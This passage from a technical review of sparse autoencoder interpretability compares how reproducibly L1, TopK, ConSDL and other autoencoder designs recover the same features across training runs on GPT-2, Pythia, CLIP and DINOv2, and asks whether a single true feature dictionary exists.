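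Autoencoders can also learn similar features because they started from the same initial weights. Another team matched features between autoencoders for neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all those autoencoders had started from the same random seed, so the shared initial weights may explain part of the match.

### L1 and TopK at equal sparsity and equal reconstruction

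Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with many more runs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each atom in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called an atom stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of those runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

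The average atom reappeared in about 75% of runs. This is much higher than the 42% of Paulo and Belrose, partly because this test ignores the encoder and uses a smaller dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues then compared several designs on the same layer:

| Autoencoder | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
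| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |

At an L0 of about 63, L1 had almost no unstable atoms, while nearly a tenth of TopK's were unstable. L1 also reconstructed worse, and Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. But L1 was still more stable when reconstruction was nearly equal. With 91 active latents, it explained 85.6% of the variance and had 0.6% unstable atoms, while TopK with 32 explained 86.2% and had 5.3%. L1 needed almost three times as many active latents to reconstruct about as well as TopK.

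In Gerasimov and colleagues' table, HierarchicalTopK had only 2.8% unstable atoms, even though it trains one dictionary with several hard limits on the count at once. This casts doubt on their suggestion that the hard limit causes most of the instability, which they based on BatchTopK being as unstable as TopK. JumpReLU, which usually penalises the count, falls between L1 and TopK in instability.

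Paulo and Belrose attribute disagreement between runs to the nonconvex loss, which has many local optima. That can't fully explain why the rules differ, because the problem is nonconvex with L1 too. Ties between dictionaries may matter more. In the earlier example with two perpendicular features, a limit of two atoms left many pairs equally good, while the L1 penalty favoured a single, slightly wrong pair. An L1 penalty may therefore lead different runs to the same incorrect dictionary.

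### Duplicates, dead latents and training length

L1's higher agreement could also be an artefact of how researchers measure it. Choi and colleagues provide data to check this, having trained autoencoders on two language models and two vision models, with three dictionary sizes from 3,072 to 12,288 atoms, three sparsity levels and three seeds. For each model, the table averages the nine combinations of dictionary size and sparsity level. Each cell gives the agreement between atoms, then the correlation between the codes of matched atoms.

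| Model | L1 | TopK | ConSDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (vision) | 0.61 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.78 / 0.73 |
| DINOv2 (vision) | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.84 / 0.78 |
| GPT-2 Small (language) | 0.81 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.88 / 0.82 |
| Pythia-160M (language) | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.85 / 0.77 |
| Average | 0.74 / 0.66 | 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.84 / 0.78 |

Overall, training runs agree about equally with L1 and TopK. Agreement is higher with L1 on language models, as in the other two studies, and higher with TopK on vision models.

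Near-duplicate atoms can inflate agreement, because a direction that appears several times in each dictionary produces several good matches. L1 autoencoders learned more near-duplicates than TopK autoencoders. But on Pythia, with 3,072 latents and an L0 of about 128, only 45 of L1's atoms were near-duplicates, too few to explain why it scored 0.84 for agreement and TopK scored 0.70. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed several atoms to match the same one, but switching to one-to-one matching barely changed which atoms had a match.

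Dead latents, which never activate, lower agreement because nothing makes their directions match across runs. The effect on L1 was largest on GPT-2 with 12,288 latents and an L0 of about 30, where L1 scored 0.42 and TopK scored 0.80. About 7,200 of L1's latents were dead. If these matched no better than random ones, at about 0.15, the live ones must have averaged about 0.8, the same as TopK. Only the TopK autoencoders had an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents, so this setting understates how consistent L1 can be.

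Training length might explain the results on vision models. Choi and colleagues trained the language autoencoders for about 122,000 updates but the vision ones for only about 10,000. If L1 training needs more updates to reach a stable dictionary, the shorter schedule would put it at a disadvantage. They didn't test this, and differences between image and text activations could also explain the results.

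Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of TopK training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. With more training, the share of unstable atoms fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, compared with 9.8% after the usual billion tokens.

Choi and colleagues also chose their settings in a way that favoured L1 and ConSDL. They fixed $k$ for TopK in advance, but for the two penalised methods they looked at every setting with an L0 within 15% of the target and kept the one with the best combination of agreement and usable atoms. This probably mattered little for L1 on Pythia, since agreement fell only from 0.90 to 0.84 as L0 rose from 31 to 126.

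### Training methods that improve agreement

Of the seven methods that Choi and colleagues tested, ConSDL, which solves a lasso for each input and then refits the coefficients, had the highest average agreement, at 0.84 for dictionaries and 0.78 for codes. It scored much higher than plain L1 on vision models but almost the same on Pythia. The code scores are less certain than the dictionary scores, because Choi and colleagues report 0.66 in one place and 0.74 in another for the same CLIP setting.

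They tested the parts of the method separately with 12,288 atoms and an L0 of about 128:

| Version | CLIP: agreement | CLIP: near-duplicates | Pythia: agreement | Pythia: near-duplicates | Pythia: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso for each input | 0.84 | 9,270 | 0.29 | 2,144 | 9,767 |
| With refitting | 0.85 | 5,564 | 0.84 | 3,191 | 0 |
| With similarity penalty | 0.70 | 56 | 0.30 | 239 | 8,652 |
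| With both | 0.78 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

On Pythia, refitting raised agreement from 0.29 to 0.84. Most of that rise seems to come from preventing dead atoms. Without refitting, 79% of the dictionary's atoms were dead, and the lasso needed a penalty twice as strong to reach a similar L0, which probably kept many atoms from ever becoming active. The few atoms that were live without refitting agreed at about 0.8, by the same rough calculation as for GPT-2, though most were near-duplicates. On CLIP, where no atoms died, refitting raised agreement by only 0.01.

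The similarity penalty made the dictionaries less redundant but not clearly more consistent between training runs. When Choi and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the refitted version, its agreement fell to 0.79 on Pythia and 0.78 on CLIP, close to the full method's 0.81 and 0.78.

As in the synthetic experiments, the lack of an exact-count version of ConSDL means that these results don't show whether L1 selection is better.

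Nelson and colleagues improved agreement while still keeping exactly 40 of 4,096 latents per input in all their autoencoders. The table shows their results for Pythia-160M, and each row adds one change to the row above. Shared latents are roughly how many of the 40 active latents two runs have in common on the same input, converted from the paper's reported overlap.

| Version | Agreement between atoms | Shared latents, out of 40 | Reconstruction error |
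|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 23 | 0.166 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.873 | 31 | 0.177 |
| Penalty on overlap between atoms | 0.858 | 28 | 0.179 |
| Encoder with five steps | 0.797 | 22 | 0.148 |

The last two rows are the versions that Nelson and colleagues call identifiable autoencoders. They say these have lower reconstruction error and better stability than TopK, but on Pythia neither version improves on TopK in every column. The gain in agreement comes from allowing negative coefficients. The overlap penalty, which they motivate with their identifiability theorem, slightly lowered agreement between the encoders' codes on Pythia but raised it on DINOv2. When a separate solver computed the codes, the penalty made them more repeatable on both models.

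On simple synthetic data, the encoder with five steps recovered nearly identical dictionaries in every run, with an agreement of 0.999. On Pythia, it had the lowest error but the worst agreement between runs. As with matching pursuit, a better solver can fit an activation more closely without finding more reproducible features.

The table also helps reconcile conflicting claims. According to Nelson and colleagues, Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that TopK autoencoders are stable, based on the cosine between matched atoms. TopK scores fairly high on that measure, at 0.813, but two TopK autoencoders agree on only about 23 of the 40 latents that describe a given input. A researcher using them to explain one of the model's answers could get rather different explanations from the two runs.

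### What the unstable features represent

A latent that appears in only one run could be noise or a real feature that the other runs missed. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent and then tested how well the description predicted when the latent was active. Latents found in more runs had better descriptions on average, but some that appeared in a single run also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865 out of 1, though the latent matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10.

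Good descriptions are weak evidence that a feature is real. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Language models could still describe many of the latents well, but few of those latents reappeared between runs. Of the two measures, only agreement between runs distinguished the trained model from the random one.

In the trained model, unstable latents tended to be active less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44%) and to respond to simpler patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. To measure how much each kind matters, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off groups of latents, using four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their lower frequency. Removing stable latents did far more damage to both the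 reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions.

TopK's instability is less serious in practice because the atoms that differ between runs carry little of the information. But rare features can still matter to a researcher looking for a rare behaviour.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable atoms occupy similar regions of the activation space in different runs. Their effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions that a set of directions fills, was 59% to 65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for stable atoms. The main directions of the unstable atoms in one run also described the unstable atoms in other runs well. So different runs may divide the same region into different atoms.

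A synthetic test showed how this could happen. Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. TopK autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although runs in this and similar tests tended to recover the region those features shared.

The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear-cut. The unstable atoms have an effective rank of about 60%, so they fill some 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, far more than a plane. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of any atom. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results support a possible mechanism but don't prove that it explains every unstable feature.

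### Is there one true dictionary?

Many researchers hope that an autoencoder can eventually list all the features a model uses. Nelson and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement between runs to optimisation, though they allow that their dictionaries may be too small. Some evidence supports this view. About half of the TopK atoms in GPT-2 reappear in almost every run, these atoms carry most of the information, and better training methods raise agreement further.

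Paulo and Belrose conclude the opposite, describing a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activation space, not a universal list of the features a model uses. Their main evidence is that larger dictionaries agree less between runs, when they should agree more if they were approaching a complete list. That trend may partly reflect the training method, because the number of reproducible atoms can keep growing even as their share of the dictionary falls. On CLIP, the largest ConSDL dictionary had about 9,000 atoms that were consistent between runs, compared with about 4,000 for L1.

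Those larger dictionaries also complicate the idea of a single list of features. A small ConSDL dictionary for CLIP had one atom for golden retrievers. A dictionary four times as large had six corresponding atoms, which responded to details such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. L1 and TopK kept nearly the same retriever atom at both sizes. The broad and detailed features could all be real, and agreement between runs of the same size doesn't show which level of detail the model uses. ConSDL's similarity penalty may also have pushed the detailed atoms apart.

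Some concepts may not correspond to single directions. A compass bearing, for example, needs two dimensions, because north, east, south and west form a circle. A dictionary could represent it with atoms for those four directions or for the four halfway between them, and neither choice is more correct. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Bhalla and colleagues (2026), who argue that concepts with several dimensions can have several valid sets of atoms, so some disagreement between runs is to be expected.

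If that is common, L1 runs could agree more only because the penalty leads to the same arbitrary choice each time. This would still help researchers reproduce one another's results, but it wouldn't make L1's atoms truer than TopK's. The synthetic test with 20 features in a plane could help settle this, but Gerasimov and colleagues ran it only with TopK. If L1 runs agreed on their atoms in the plane but missed the planted directions, their consistency would come from the penalty rather than the data.
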